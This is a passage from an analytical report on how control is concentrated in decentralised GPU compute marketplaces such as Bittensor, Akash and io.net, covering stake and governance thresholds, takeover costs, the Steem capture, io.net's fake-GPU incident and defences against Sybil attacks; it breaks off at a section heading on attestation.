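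Competition does nothing about harm that customers can't see. They notice high prices and missing machines, but a provider that copies a prompt can still return a good answer, so the customer has no reason to leave. Even a suspicious customer may move to another account belonging to the same owner. I therefore expect competition to restrain a dominant provider's prices much better than its spying.

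### How concentrated the providers are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each participant's percentage share and adds up the results. A value near 0 means low concentration and a value near 10,000 means one party has almost everything, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer*. Four equal providers would score 4 × 25², or 2,500.

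Nobody seems to publish reliable provider shares for Akash, Render, io.net or Golem, so there is no sound HHI for any of them. The published figures are mostly totals, which are of little use for measuring concentration. For example, AMBCrypto counted 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs on Akash in May 2026. With those totals, the HHI would be about 167 if the GPUs were spread as evenly as possible, but about 5,250 if one provider had 157 of them and the other 60 had one each.

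Akash records its leases on a public chain, so someone could add up each provider account's share of the market. That would still count accounts instead of owners. A company with half of the market adds 2,500 to the HHI if it uses one account, but only 250 if it splits its business evenly across ten.

*EconAgentic in DePIN Markets* (2025), a study of networks that use tokens to organise physical equipment, proposes measuring the fraction of machines run by outsiders rather than by the core team. It notes that data on machine operators may be harder to get than data on tokens. The fraction would help to show whether the founders still own most of the hardware, but it would miss capture by an outsider, because a network whose machines all belonged to one outside company would get a perfect score.

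Own Your Mind scores fourteen networks out of 20 for who runs the machines and whether anyone can join. Golem gets 14 and Akash 12. io.net gets only 10 despite drawing GPUs from more than 138 countries, and Render comes last with 6 despite having about 15,670 registered operators. The scores are one author's judgement, and the author holds Akash, Golem and Render tokens. None of the scores shows what share the largest provider has.

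There are better figures for other kinds of power. NodeStake's *Akash*, a page of staking statistics, gives an HHI of 443 for Akash's validators, about the same as for 23 validators with equal stakes. This figure measures only stake, so it isn't evidence that Akash's GPUs are widely owned. For Bitcoin's mining pools, D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* gives an HHI of 1,491 and labels the result "unconcentrated", although three pools control more than half of the hash rate. The HHI was designed to judge competition, and even an accurate one can look reassuring when a few participants could collude to cross a security threshold.

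### Networks where compute carries votes

Some networks do allocate votes by computing power, and on these a hardware majority can be dangerous in much the same way as on Bitcoin. One is Qubic, whose miners disrupted Monero in 2025. Its own ledger depends on 676 computers called Computors. According to Qubic, operators compete for these places every week by running AI-related mining tasks, and the 676 with the most solutions qualify. At least 451 Computors must agree on each result.

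Qubic's Computors agree on one final result for each "tick", its equivalent of a block, so an attacker can't use the usual method of overtaking it later with a longer chain. Valis' *An Unofficial Qubic Interim Whitepaper* claims that a 51% attack on Qubic is impossible, which is right about that method. But mining still decides who fills the 676 Computor places, and an attacker with 451 of them could decide which transactions go through. With only 226, it could block everyone else's transactions, because the other 450 Computors would be one short of a quorum.

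The attacker may not even need half of the computing power to get those places. Suppose 676 honest operators have equal amounts of it, and an attacker enters m candidates that are each very slightly stronger. The attacker wins m places with a share of the total computing power of about

m / (676 + m).

The attacker would need 25% of the computing power to win the 226 places needed to block transactions, and 40% to win the 451 needed to control them. The attacker benefits because honest operators who narrowly miss a place have wasted their effort. If the honest operators coordinated perfectly to pool their machines behind 226 candidates, the attacker would need about two-thirds of the computing power to win 451 places. The real figure would probably be between 40% and two-thirds.

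Qubic also has an Arbitrator, which sets the parameters of the mining task, publishes the list of Computors and can replace those that perform badly. Qubic's *Arbitrator* acknowledges that nobody knows who controls the Arbitrator, though it is rumoured to be the development team. The Computors can collectively replace the Arbitrator if it misbehaves, but this does not help if an attacker holds most of the Computor places.

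Gonka, a network for AI computing, ties voting power to the amount of compute it has verified. Product Science's white paper for the network describes timed computing contests and a validation method that assumes an honest majority. An attacker with a majority could presumably approve its own false results and gain still more votes.

Gonka gives extra votes to three "Genesis Guardians", validators that its team runs. *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* says they are meant to prevent a "67% takeover" while the network is small. The software sets their combined voting power at a third of everyone else's, or about 25% of the total, however little compute they contribute. An attacker then needs about 89% of the remaining votes, instead of 67%, to reach two-thirds of the total. To hold more than one-third, which is enough to stop new blocks, it needs about 44% of the remaining votes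 instead of 33%.

The boost ends automatically once the network is old enough and has enough computing power. Gonka is old enough but still well short of the computing power required. Until it gets there, its protection against a hostile majority depends on trusting its founders with a quarter of the votes.

Gonka also makes it harder to seize votes with rented GPUs. Under its newer rules, a new or returning participant has no validator power in its first epoch, the period after which the network recalculates votes. Participants also have to lock up coins to activate 80% of the voting weight their compute earns. If everyone else had locked enough coins and an attacker had locked none, the attacker would need more than 83% of the compute to get half of the votes, before counting the Guardians. These rules make an attack more expensive, but votes no longer depend on compute alone.

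In Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, compute carries votes on the answers to customers' questions instead of on the ledger.

Many machines answer the same question, and each then compares pairs of the others' answers and picks the better one in each pair. The network combines these comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to those from machines with a good reputation, and returns the top answer to the customer.

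To join, a machine has to pass a set of test questions, which Larin and colleagues call a "compute stake". The test makes it hard to pose as a thousand machines without the hardware to run them. It is a much weaker obstacle for someone who owns a thousand capable GPUs, since each of them can pass. Larin and colleagues also argue that nobody can buy a reputation because it belongs to a particular cryptographic key, but an owner could sell the key.

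A majority on Fortytwo could also reinforce itself, because part of a machine's reputation depends on how often it agrees with the final ranking. Suppose an attacker controls 51% of the machines, all reputations start at 0.5, and each round replaces a tenth of a machine's reputation with its latest agreement score. If the attacker's machines always agree with the result and the honest ones never do, the attacker's share of the votes rises from 51% to about 83% in ten rounds. Honest machines would sometimes agree with the result, so the attacker's share would rise more slowly than this, but it would still rise.

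Fortytwo tries to catch such groups by looking for machines that rank one another in the top half unusually often. Machines ranking at random would do so about half of the time, and the penalty typically starts at 60%. An attacker could stay at that limit by colluding in only one round out of five, perhaps when a customer asked something worth manipulating. Larin and colleagues report simulations in which running several colluding identities is never profitable if the penalty is strong and joining costs much more than operating. Their calculation counts only the network's rewards, so it doesn't cover an attacker who profits from the false answer itself.

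In their tests, the system also stayed usable, with performance above 70%, when up to 30% of the machines gave random or hostile rankings. They say the reputation weights let it tolerate more bad machines than the one-third limit of classical voting systems, but the range they describe as usable ends at 30%, just below that limit.

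## Finding out who controls the ledger, the scores and the rules

On most compute marketplaces, supplying GPUs gives no voting power, so an assessor has to find out who produces the settlement chain's blocks, who scores the work and who can change the software. These are often three formally separate groups, but in practice they can be the same few people. Bittensor is a good network to practise on because it documents its arrangements fairly openly and one of its best-known teams left in 2026 over this issue.

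### The stake needed to halt or write a chain

Many newer chains, including Akash's, use Byzantine fault-tolerant voting, which keeps honest participants in agreement even if some others lie or stop responding. Validators vote on each block in proportion to their stake, and a block becomes final once validators holding more than two-thirds of the total stake have approved it.

The two-thirds rule prevents two conflicting blocks from both becoming final, as long as dishonest validators hold no more than a third of the stake. Each block would need approval from more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators holding more than one-third (2/3 + 2/3 − 1) would have to vote for both blocks, which honest validators never do.

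| One party's share of the stake | What it can do |
|---|---|
| More than one-third | Halt the chain by refusing to vote, or refuse to approve any block that contains a particular payment |
| More than one-half | Usually win votes on the rules, but not finalise blocks alone |
| More than two-thirds | Finalise whatever blocks it likes and censor anyone |

Even a share above two-thirds doesn't let the party spend other people's coins, unless it also controls the software.

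The number of tokens an attacker needs to reach these thresholds depends on where it gets them. Suppose validators have staked S tokens in total. An attacker who buys tokens from existing stakers needs a little over S/3 to halt the chain and a little over 2S/3 to write it. If it stakes previously unstaked tokens instead, its stake increases the total, so it needs more than S/2 to halt the chain and 2S to write it.

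By the staking figures given earlier, Akash's stake was about as concentrated as if 23 validators held equal amounts. In that case, eight validators could halt the chain and sixteen could add blocks without the others. Real stakes are unequal, so fewer than eight of the largest validators could probably halt it.

Votes on the rules can be easier to win than votes on blocks, because many holders don't vote. Turnout in Akash's vote on moving its token to Solana was 69.4%. If a simple majority of the votes cast is enough, as is usual on chains of this type, a holder with 35% of the stake could have outvoted all other voters combined.

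### How exchanges helped to capture Steem

People can vote with tokens they don't own. In 2020 this allowed a buyer to take over Steem, a blockchain built for a social network.

Steem's holders elected twenty main block producers, called witnesses. Each staked coin could support up to thirty candidates at full weight, so the side with the most votes could win all twenty seats instead of a proportional number. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought Steemit, the company that created Steem. Steemit held roughly a fifth of all the coins, which it had mined at the start and promised not to vote with. The witnesses didn't trust the new owner to keep that promise, so they installed software that froze the company's coins.

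On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked coins that customers had deposited and voted for Sun's candidates. Those candidates took all twenty seats and removed the freeze, so Steemit could vote with its own coins as well. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes, but by then Sun's side had a strong position of its own. On 20 March Sun's opponents copied the chain under the name Hive, leaving out Steemit's coins. In May the witnesses on the original chain changed the rules to take 23.6 million coins, worth about $5 million, from opponents' accounts.

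Before the takeover, a list of Steem's largest owners would have missed most of the danger, because exchanges could vote with tokens owned by customers who had no plan to vote together. An assessor should therefore count tokens by who can vote with them, including exchanges and staking services. Steem also shows that an actor who captures a ledger can go on to capture the rules and then people's money. The community could escape because anyone can copy a public ledger. Providers on a compute marketplace could also copy the ledger and point their GPUs at the copy, but customers and exchanges would have to follow them.

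### Who produces Bittensor's blocks

A takeover like Steem's wouldn't work against Bittensor's present chain, because someone who bought most of its token, TAO, would still have no vote on blocks. According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, the network uses proof of authority, under which only approved validators can produce blocks or vote on them, and owning TAO doesn't make someone a validator. A block becomes final once validators with more than two-thirds of the voting weight vote for it.

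According to Bittensor's *Questions and Answers*, the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, produces the ledger's blocks. The usual thresholds for how much control one actor needs to capture a network are therefore little help in judging Bittensor's safety, because the Foundation already exceeds them all. Other people can run their own copies of the software and check the blocks, which would expose an invalid transaction. They would find it harder to prove that the Foundation had quietly left out a valid one.

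In August 2026 the plan was to start selecting block producers by stake within roughly a year, with no fixed date. Bittensor's *Releases*, which by November listed upgrades up to a forthcoming version 487, includes no such change. The Foundation was therefore almost certainly still producing the blocks in early December 2026.

### How Yuma Consensus turns stake into scores

Control over blocks doesn't decide who earns Bittensor's new tokens from day to day. That depends on the scores that each subnet's own validators give its miners, which a formula called Yuma Consensus combines. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, an empirical study of the network, set out the version in use until February 2025:

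1. Validator i gives miner j a score Wᵢⱼ. The validator's stake Sᵢ, which includes tokens that other people have delegated to it, determines how much the score counts.
2. For each miner, the formula finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake would support. This benchmark, W̄ⱼ, is in effect a stake-weighted median.
3. It cuts every higher score down to the benchmark, so each validator's score becomes min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ).
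4. It multiplies the remaining scores by stake and adds them up, giving the miner a total Rⱼ.
5. The miner receives the fraction Rⱼ / ΣRₖ of the tokens set aside for miners.

Suppose honest validators score a poor miner 0.1 and a good miner 0.9. An attacker who owns the poor miner scores it 1 and the good one 0.

| Attacker's share of the stake | Poor miner's share of the rewards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
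| 25% | 13% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 49% | 18% |
| 51% | 100% |

Below half, the attacker's inflated score has no effect, because the formula cuts it back to 0.1, but the attacker still gains a little by withholding its support from the good miner. Above half, the attacker sets the benchmarks, so it can keep the poor miner's score at 1 and cut the good miner's to 0, however highly everyone else rates that miner. This is much closer to a 51% attack than anything a provider can do by owning GPUs.

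Validators also earn more when they agree with the majority. The formula pulls a validator's out-of-line scores towards the trimmed ones before it calculates that validator's pay:

W̃ᵢⱼ = (1 − β)Wᵢⱼ + βW̄ᵢⱼ,

where W̄ᵢⱼ is the trimmed score and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages a lone validator from favouring its friends. But it also penalises a lone validator who has noticed something that the others missed, and it rewards the lazy strategy of copying other people's scores.

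A planned option called Null Consensus could lower the threshold further. Bittensor's release list describes it as basing miners' incentives on the validator with the highest stake. This appears to mean that, on subnets that choose the option, the validator with the most stake could set the rewards alone, even with much less than half of the total.

### How few wallets made a majority

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, measured how concentrated Bittensor's stake had become. They collected 6.66 million daily records for 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets then active, from March 2023 to February 2025.

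| Measure, within each subnet | All wallets' stake, median | Validators' stake only, median |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by the richest 1% of wallets | 90% | 66% |
| Gini coefficient (0 is equal, 1 is one holder) | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| HHI on the 10,000-point scale | 886 | 600 |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held 51% of the stake, which would be fewer than five wallets in a subnet of 500. Stake tended to be less concentrated in larger and older subnets, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), but a few large holders still controlled some subnets with over 10,000 wallets.

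The figures for all wallets somewhat overstate the problem because they include miners, who earn tokens by working and don't need to hold many. The validators' figures are a fairer test of who controls the scores, and they are still very high. If one owner has several wallets, the real coalition is smaller than the wallet count suggests. A large validator, however, may be voting with tokens that thousands of delegators could move elsewhere.

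A more serious limitation is that the study's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor gave each subnet its own token, called alpha, and changed how it values subnets. The study is good evidence that stake-weighted scoring can depend on very few wallets, but an assessor can't use it to establish who controls a particular subnet now.

Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake a wallet holds above the 88th percentile. On past data, this cap raised the smallest share of wallets that could form a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the test assumes that holders wouldn't respond to the cap. A large holder could get round it by splitting its tokens among many wallets, which is a Sybil attack.

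The paper also found that validators' rewards closely followed their stake, with correlations of roughly 0.80 to 0.95 in each subnet. For miners, the correlation between reward and performance was only 0.10 to 0.30. Performance was measured by the scores validators gave, so even this weak correlation doesn't show that the network paid for good work.

### The key that can change everything

Whoever can replace Bittensor's software can also replace Yuma Consensus, the list of block producers and the record of who owns what. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Triumvirate has that power. It is a set of three Opentensor Foundation keys, any two of which can use a command called sudo. The Foundation appointed the keyholders, who are developers, according to another page of Bittensor's documentation. This is a root key with a modest safeguard, since a thief would have to steal two keys and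 a rogue keyholder would need one accomplice.

Bittensor's earlier design had a stronger safeguard, at least in theory. Bittensor argued that an attacker would have to compromise a Triumvirate member and also control most of the seats in a senate of large stakeholders. Bittensor has since removed the senate's voting system from its software, so token holders now have no on-chain vote.

The planned replacement has two stages, which Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out in detail:

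- One of up to twenty approved proposers submits a change. Two of the three Triumvirate members must approve it within seven days.
- Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to object. Sixteen seats go to the accounts with the most stake and sixteen to the owners of the most highly priced subnets, and the seats change hands every sixty days.
- If at least 51% object, the change fails. If at least 75% approve, it takes effect at once. If most reviewers do nothing, it takes effect when the time runs out.

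With all 32 seats filled, seventeen reviewers would have to notice a bad upgrade, understand it and vote against it within two days to stop it. This is a real check on obvious abuse but a weak one on a subtle change buried in a large release. The reviewers also couldn't propose changes themselves. Under the plan, Triumvirate members and proposers can be replaced only through the same process, so the Triumvirate could block its own replacement.

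In May 2026 Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder (known online as "Const"), promised the new system for that summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The system hadn't gone live by August, and November's release list doesn't include it. On this evidence, the Triumvirate still held full control in December 2026. Even after launch, the second stage will add no protection until the network has filled the reviewers' seats.

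### Covenant AI's exit

The formal arrangement doesn't show whether the three keyholders act independently. On 9 April 2026 Sam Dare, founder of Covenant AI, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor because, he said, Steeves controlled the Triumvirate. Dare called it "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant ran three subnets and had used the network to train Covenant-72B, a large language model. TAO fell by about 15% within two hours of the announcement.

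Steeves answered Dare's specific accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026):

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the new tokens going to Covenant's subnets | "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions"; selling subnet tokens had changed the payments, as any holder's sale would |
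| Steeves took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | Steeves had briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, and then restored the power |
| Steeves declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete without due process | Steeves didn't know what this referred to |
| Steeves used large token sales as pressure | The sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams |

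Steeves didn't respond to the broader claim about control of the Triumvirate. On the same day as Dare's announcement, a website called Tao Papers published what it described as whistleblowers' documents. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported the site's claim that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other keyholders signed within minutes. A lead developer might reasonably prepare most upgrades. The speed of the other signatures is more worrying, if the claim is true, because the second signature is supposed to be the check. The keyholders may, however, have reviewed the code beforehand.

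The denial about suspending payments is plausible in a narrow sense. A month later, TAO Daily's *Bittensor's New Inference Layer Landed this Week* described a new operation for disabling payments to specific subnets, which suggests that there was no simple way to do this in April. But two keyholders could have added one at any time. Steeves's account also confirms that a large investor could reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens, which requires no special privilege.

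Dare had financial interests too. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Many in the community saw the exit as cashing out at other investors' expense. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't reduce the Triumvirate's power. The official documents confirm that three Foundation keys could override everyone else, and the dispute is about how they were used.

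### Taking over a subnet with locked tokens

Covenant's departure showed that Dare could leave and keep collecting the owner's 18% of new tokens, because subnet ownership was permanent. Bittensor responded with Conviction, which lets people challenge a subnet's owner by locking up that subnet's alpha tokens.

Locked tokens gradually earn a score, also called conviction, for an account that the holder chooses. With a permanent lock of m tokens, the score after t days is

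c = m(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where τ is about 43 days. If one account's score exceeds 18% of the subnet's eligible tokens and is the highest on the subnet, that account becomes the owner. Bittensor's *Conviction locks* adds that the subnet must be at least a year old, and that eligible tokens exclude those that the network itself owns or has destroyed.

A challenger who locks more tokens gets there sooner:

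| Challenger's share of eligible tokens | Time to pass the 18% bar |
|---|---|
| 18% | Never |
| 20% | 100 days |
| 25% | 55 days |
| 30% | 40 days |
| 50% | 19 days |

Tokens locked in support of the current owner count in full immediately. An attentive owner can therefore wait for a challenge to appear, then stop it by gathering more tokens than the challenger. This favours owners with money or loyal supporters, and leaves neglected subnets open to a takeover.

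The threshold was lower when Conviction began to decide ownership in July. The locks on a subnet had to total only 10% of its tokens, and the account with the highest score won, according to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026). An owner's defensive locks counted towards that total, so they could help a challenger trigger the contest. A change in August accidentally made takeovers even cheaper. The present rule replaced it on 14 August, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)*.

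Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough to qualify. The median under the new rule was 3,915 TAO, or about $1 million at $262 per TAO, the price it fell to after Covenant's exit. Five subnets would have cost less than 1,000 TAO to take over. On another 21, a challenger couldn't have bought enough tokens in a single purchase at any price.

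These prices only approximate the cost of an attack. A buyer could perhaps pay less by accumulating tokens over months or buying privately from large holders. The attacker also keeps the tokens and earns from them while they are locked, although their price could collapse if everyone else left.

Steeves relied on that last point in April when community members asked about hostile takeovers. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, Steeves argued that other holders could sell while the attacker's tokens were locked, and that validators could refuse to cooperate. Both deter someone who wants a profitable subnet, but they matter less to a competitor who wants to ruin one. Steeves also said that a takeover would need the whole community of holders to side with the attacker. Under the rule Bittensor adopted, however, an attacker can succeed by passing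 18% if the other holders don't lock more in the owner's favour.

The 18% threshold is also harder to justify now. Bittensor explained it as matching the owner's share of new tokens, but since October owners have been able to set that share anywhere up to 33%. A successful challenger could therefore raise its own share, even though the threshold for taking control has not changed.

Conviction makes it harder for a founder to keep control of a subnet after abandoning it. It also makes capture by an outsider easier than under permanent ownership, because there is now a procedure with a known price, though it is public and slow. In August the owner's account was leading on every eligible subnet, so nobody was close to a takeover. Conviction gives nobody a way to challenge the Triumvirate, which can still change Conviction's rules.

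### When central power stopped a theft

Bittensor's central control was useful in July 2024, when a thief began emptying users' wallets. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), somebody had in May used leaked credentials to publish a fake version of Bittensor's software. The fake version sent users' private keys to the attacker, who waited until July to use them.

The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the thefts began at 7:06 p.m. on 2 July and that the Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 the Foundation cut off the block producers, which stopped all transactions. By then the attacker had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

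The Foundation halted the chain fifteen minutes after noticing the problem. On a chain with independent validators, validators who together held more than a third of the stake would have had to agree to stop. That can take hours, and a thief with working keys needs only minutes. The fast response probably saved some users' money, though it is hard to know how much.

Stopping the chain also kept honest users from moving their tokens, and the chain still wasn't running normally about 35 hours after the last transaction. The Foundation could use the same switch to stop the network for a bad reason, or a government could order it to. The theft didn't result from a flaw in the chain, so decentralising the block producers wouldn't have prevented it.

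Bittensor's root key can stop a thief, but it can also rewrite the ledger, and it has no expiry date. A network could instead give a small group a narrower emergency key that can only pause payments for, say, 48 hours. If the group misused or lost the key, this would only delay payments.

### Akash, Render, io.net and Golem

The same checks give quite different results on the other marketplaces. Three of them use a larger blockchain that they don't control, so their ledgers are hard to capture, but whoever runs the service still has a good deal of power.

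| Network | Who produces the blocks | Who can change the software | Who could freeze payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | About 100 validators on its own chain, for now | Token holders vote, and validators install the new version | Validators with more than a third of the stake, by halting the chain; token holders, through an upgrade |
| Render | Solana's validators | The Render Network Foundation and OTOY, the company behind the software, with token holders voting on proposals | Probably the Foundation, which distributes providers' rewards |
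| io.net | Solana's validators | The company, which runs a closed-source platform | Probably the company, by ruling that a provider's machines don't qualify |
| Golem | Validators on Ethereum and Polygon, a cheaper chain linked to it | Golem's developers publish updates, and each user decides whether to install them | No single party on Golem, though a customer may fail to pay |

Golem is the least centrally controlled of these networks, but its providers have to trust customers more. An operator that can freeze payments can also make a dishonest customer pay, and Golem has no such operator. Users who hold Golem's token on Polygon still depend on whoever administers the bridge between Polygon and Ethereum.

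On Solana, an assessor can check some of these controls on the public ledger. A program may have an "upgrade authority", an account that can replace its code, and a token may have a "freeze authority", an account that can stop individual holders from moving it. If one person's key controls either account, that person can use its power alone, however many validators Solana has. Akash's token holders should ask who will hold these powers before they vote on moving the marketplace, since the move could give control of upgrades to a few keyholders instead of a public vote.

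## Checking that the machines exist and have separate owners

In April 2024, io.net found attempts to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to its network. The company was about to launch a token and planned to reward people who supplied hardware, so someone who registered one machine as a thousand could collect far more than their share. Ahmad Shadid, then its chief executive, called it a Sybil attack, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

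Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two ways people deceived io.net. Some sold virtual GPUs, which software presents as separate physical cards. Others used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public list. Both tricks presumably worked because io.net relied on what machines reported about themselves.

io.net's public hardware count had recently passed 500,000. Its tests "verified" 120,000 machines, but people had fooled those tests too. The company finally counted about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and usable in a cluster. Some of the other 108,000 "verified" machines may have been real but offline, but the label was clearly unreliable.

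According to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), io.net's security update required providers to restart their software, and honest providers who hadn't done so also disappeared from the count. The sudden drop in connections, from 600,000 to 10,000, is therefore weaker evidence of fraud than it looks.

Critics doubted the company's figures. Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceuticals executive, pointed to GPU totals that didn't match, and others found the numbers hard to verify independently. An io.net executive hinted that Shkreli was planning a rival product. Even if he was, that doesn't establish how many GPUs there were. The same executive said the network still served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If those were GPU-hours, fewer than 140 GPUs running full time could have supplied them, so this usage wasn't evidence that even 12,000 GPUs existed.

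io.net responded with firewalls, patches and a new security model. Under its current rules, a new machine waits 12 hours before customers can hire it, idle machines solve a puzzle every hour, and owners lock up a deposit. The total of verified GPUs that the company claimed in 2026 is only as good as these checks.

### Douceur's result

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved in 2002 that a network without a trusted authority to certify identities can't rule out Sybil attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions. The argument has four parts:

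- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ρ participants.
- If the network doesn't test everyone at the same time, one machine can pass the test under one name, then another, without limit.
- If newcomers need q existing members to vouch for them, an attacker with q accepted identities can vouch for as many fake ones as it likes.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can collect enough vouchers for several identities. With 100 honest members and ten vouchers required, it could get ten.

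An attacker gains influence by running several identities. If a network can tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest, and each dishonest owner can run ten, it can tolerate only one dishonest owner in thirty.

Ruling this out would require participants to have nearly equal resources and to run all their tests at the same moment. Providers in a compute marketplace don't meet the first condition, because one may have a gaming card and another a datacentre. A trusted authority could solve the problem by giving every owner exactly one identity, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority does so.

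Most networks therefore try to make extra identities expensive. The table runs roughly from the cheapest defence for an attacker to the most expensive.

| Defence | What passing it proves | How one rich owner still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration puzzle | Someone did some computing once | Solves one puzzle per identity |
| Deposit | Someone locked up money | Locks up more money |
| Timed benchmark | Suitable hardware answered in time | Runs enough real GPUs |
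| Reputation | The account has behaved well so far | Runs many accounts honestly, or buys them |
| Attestation | A genuine chip is running the expected software | Buys many genuine chips |

### Charging for identities over time

A registration puzzle works like Bitcoin's proof of work, except that a newcomer solves it only once. If an identity costs $10 to create and stays active for a year, that is about a tenth of a cent per hour. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) argues that networks should also charge for keeping identities active, because active identities receive votes and rewards repeatedly.

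Repeating a test isn't enough if the test is too easy. In experiments, one processor core signed "still here" messages for about 80,000 identities within two seconds. Repeated hash puzzles take more computation, but a single gaming GPU can hash as fast as about 3,500 ordinary cores, and a Bitcoin mining machine as fast as about 65 million.

Maleki and colleagues propose a different test:

1. At the start of each period, a public source publishes a random number that nobody could have predicted.
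2. Each participant combines it with their own key and the period's number, which gives every identity a different starting point.
3. From there the participant runs a verifiable delay function, a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't speed it up, and checking the answer takes only 15 to 33 milliseconds.
4. Everyone has the same deadline, so a processor has little time to finish one identity's work and start on another's.

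Let A be the speed of the attacker's fastest processor relative to the slowest honest one. Keeping s identities active for T periods then costs at least

s × T / A

times what an honest participant spends in one period. A is between 2 and 8 for ordinary processors, and might be about 28 for a purpose-built chip. In the experiments, with a delay that nearly filled the period, each core could keep exactly one identity active.

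The attack would still cost little. With hourly tests of ten seconds, an attacker with a million identities would need about 143,000 cores at the same moment. Renting them for the tests would cost roughly $27,000 a month at the cheapest cloud price Maleki and colleagues found, with a one-minute minimum charge. At March 2026 prices, Bittensor paid out many times that in a single day, so an attacker might find the expense worthwhile. The test also runs on ordinary processors, so passing it doesn't show that anyone has a GPU.

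### Deposits and spot checks

io.net's deposit is 200 of its tokens per card, multiplied by up to ten or so for more valuable hardware. A server with eight H100s, a datacentre GPU made by NVIDIA, requires 16,000 tokens. Someone who claimed to have a thousand H100s would need 2 million. The owner can withdraw the deposit after a two-week wait, so the cost of an undetected fraud is only the lost interest and the risk that the token's price falls.

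A deposit therefore needs checks behind it. Suppose a provider gains G by overstating its hardware and loses its deposit D if a check catches it first. Cheating doesn't pay on average if the chance p of being caught satisfies

p > G / (G + D).

With a gain of $100 and a deposit of $900, the network has to catch more than one cheat in ten. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* develops the same idea for a network of GPU servers, tying the frequency of spot checks to the present value of what a provider could gain by over-claiming. In April 2024 io.net had not yet launched its token, so providers had no token deposit to lose. When the deposit is zero, the formula requires a network to catch every cheat.

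None of this deters an owner who registers 500 real machines under 500 names. Each machine passes its checks, so the owner keeps every deposit.

### Timed benchmarks and fingerprints

A network can also ask a machine to do a task that only the claimed hardware could finish quickly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests four such challenges: hash puzzles, calculations that must be done in strict sequence, large matrix multiplications, and reading data that should be in the GPU's own memory. Matrix multiplication is especially useful because modern GPUs have dedicated circuits for it, so an ordinary processor answers too late. In the memory test, a machine that has to fetch the data from elsewhere is noticeably slower. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indicators of what a GPU is doing, not as proof.

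The pass mark is hard to set. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* compared ratings calibrated on real workloads with ratings from manufacturers' data sheets and found that they differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X. A network that relied on data sheets could fail an honest provider or pass a cheaper chip.

Douceur's point about simultaneous tests also applies to io.net, which tells providers to expect up to 15 minutes of load from each hourly puzzle. If it sent the puzzles at staggered times, one GPU could answer for four claimed machines. io.net also checks each machine's memory, which is harder to share if the data has to stay there. But a test that fills the memory leaves no room for paying work. The company doesn't give the puzzle to machines that customers have already hired.

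A more ambitious approach is to recognise individual cards. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each of a GPU's processing units took to read different parts of its memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, so a network could record it and notice if the same card appeared under two names. They told two cards apart with 100% accuracy, but the cards were different models. Telling apart cards of the same model is harder and matters most in a network full of H100s, but for this they rely on earlier research.

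Alpay and Alpay also estimated where GPUs were. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a reply arrives after 0.79 milliseconds, the machine is at most

½ × 0.00079 × 200,000 = 79 km

away. By combining measurements from 168 places, they put one GPU within 44 km of its claimed datacentre. A provider can delay its replies to seem further away, but it can't make them arrive sooner. It could have a machine elsewhere answer on its behalf, which is why they combine location with the card's fingerprint. They recommend the method for cooperative hosts and don't claim that it is tamper-proof. Even a perfect location wouldn't identify the owner, since one owner can use ten datacentres and ten owners can share one.

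### Reputation

A record of reliability takes time to build, so an attacker can't get one by renting GPUs for an afternoon. *Distributed Proof Generation* proposes sharing cryptographic work among many machines, choosing reliable ones more often but limiting their advantage. Without a limit, a large owner who joined early could become very hard to displace.

However, reputation discourages quick fraud more than a patient takeover, because a large owner may lose no money by waiting. Someone with 500 GPUs can rent them out honestly under 500 names and earn money while every name builds a good record.

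### How attestation works

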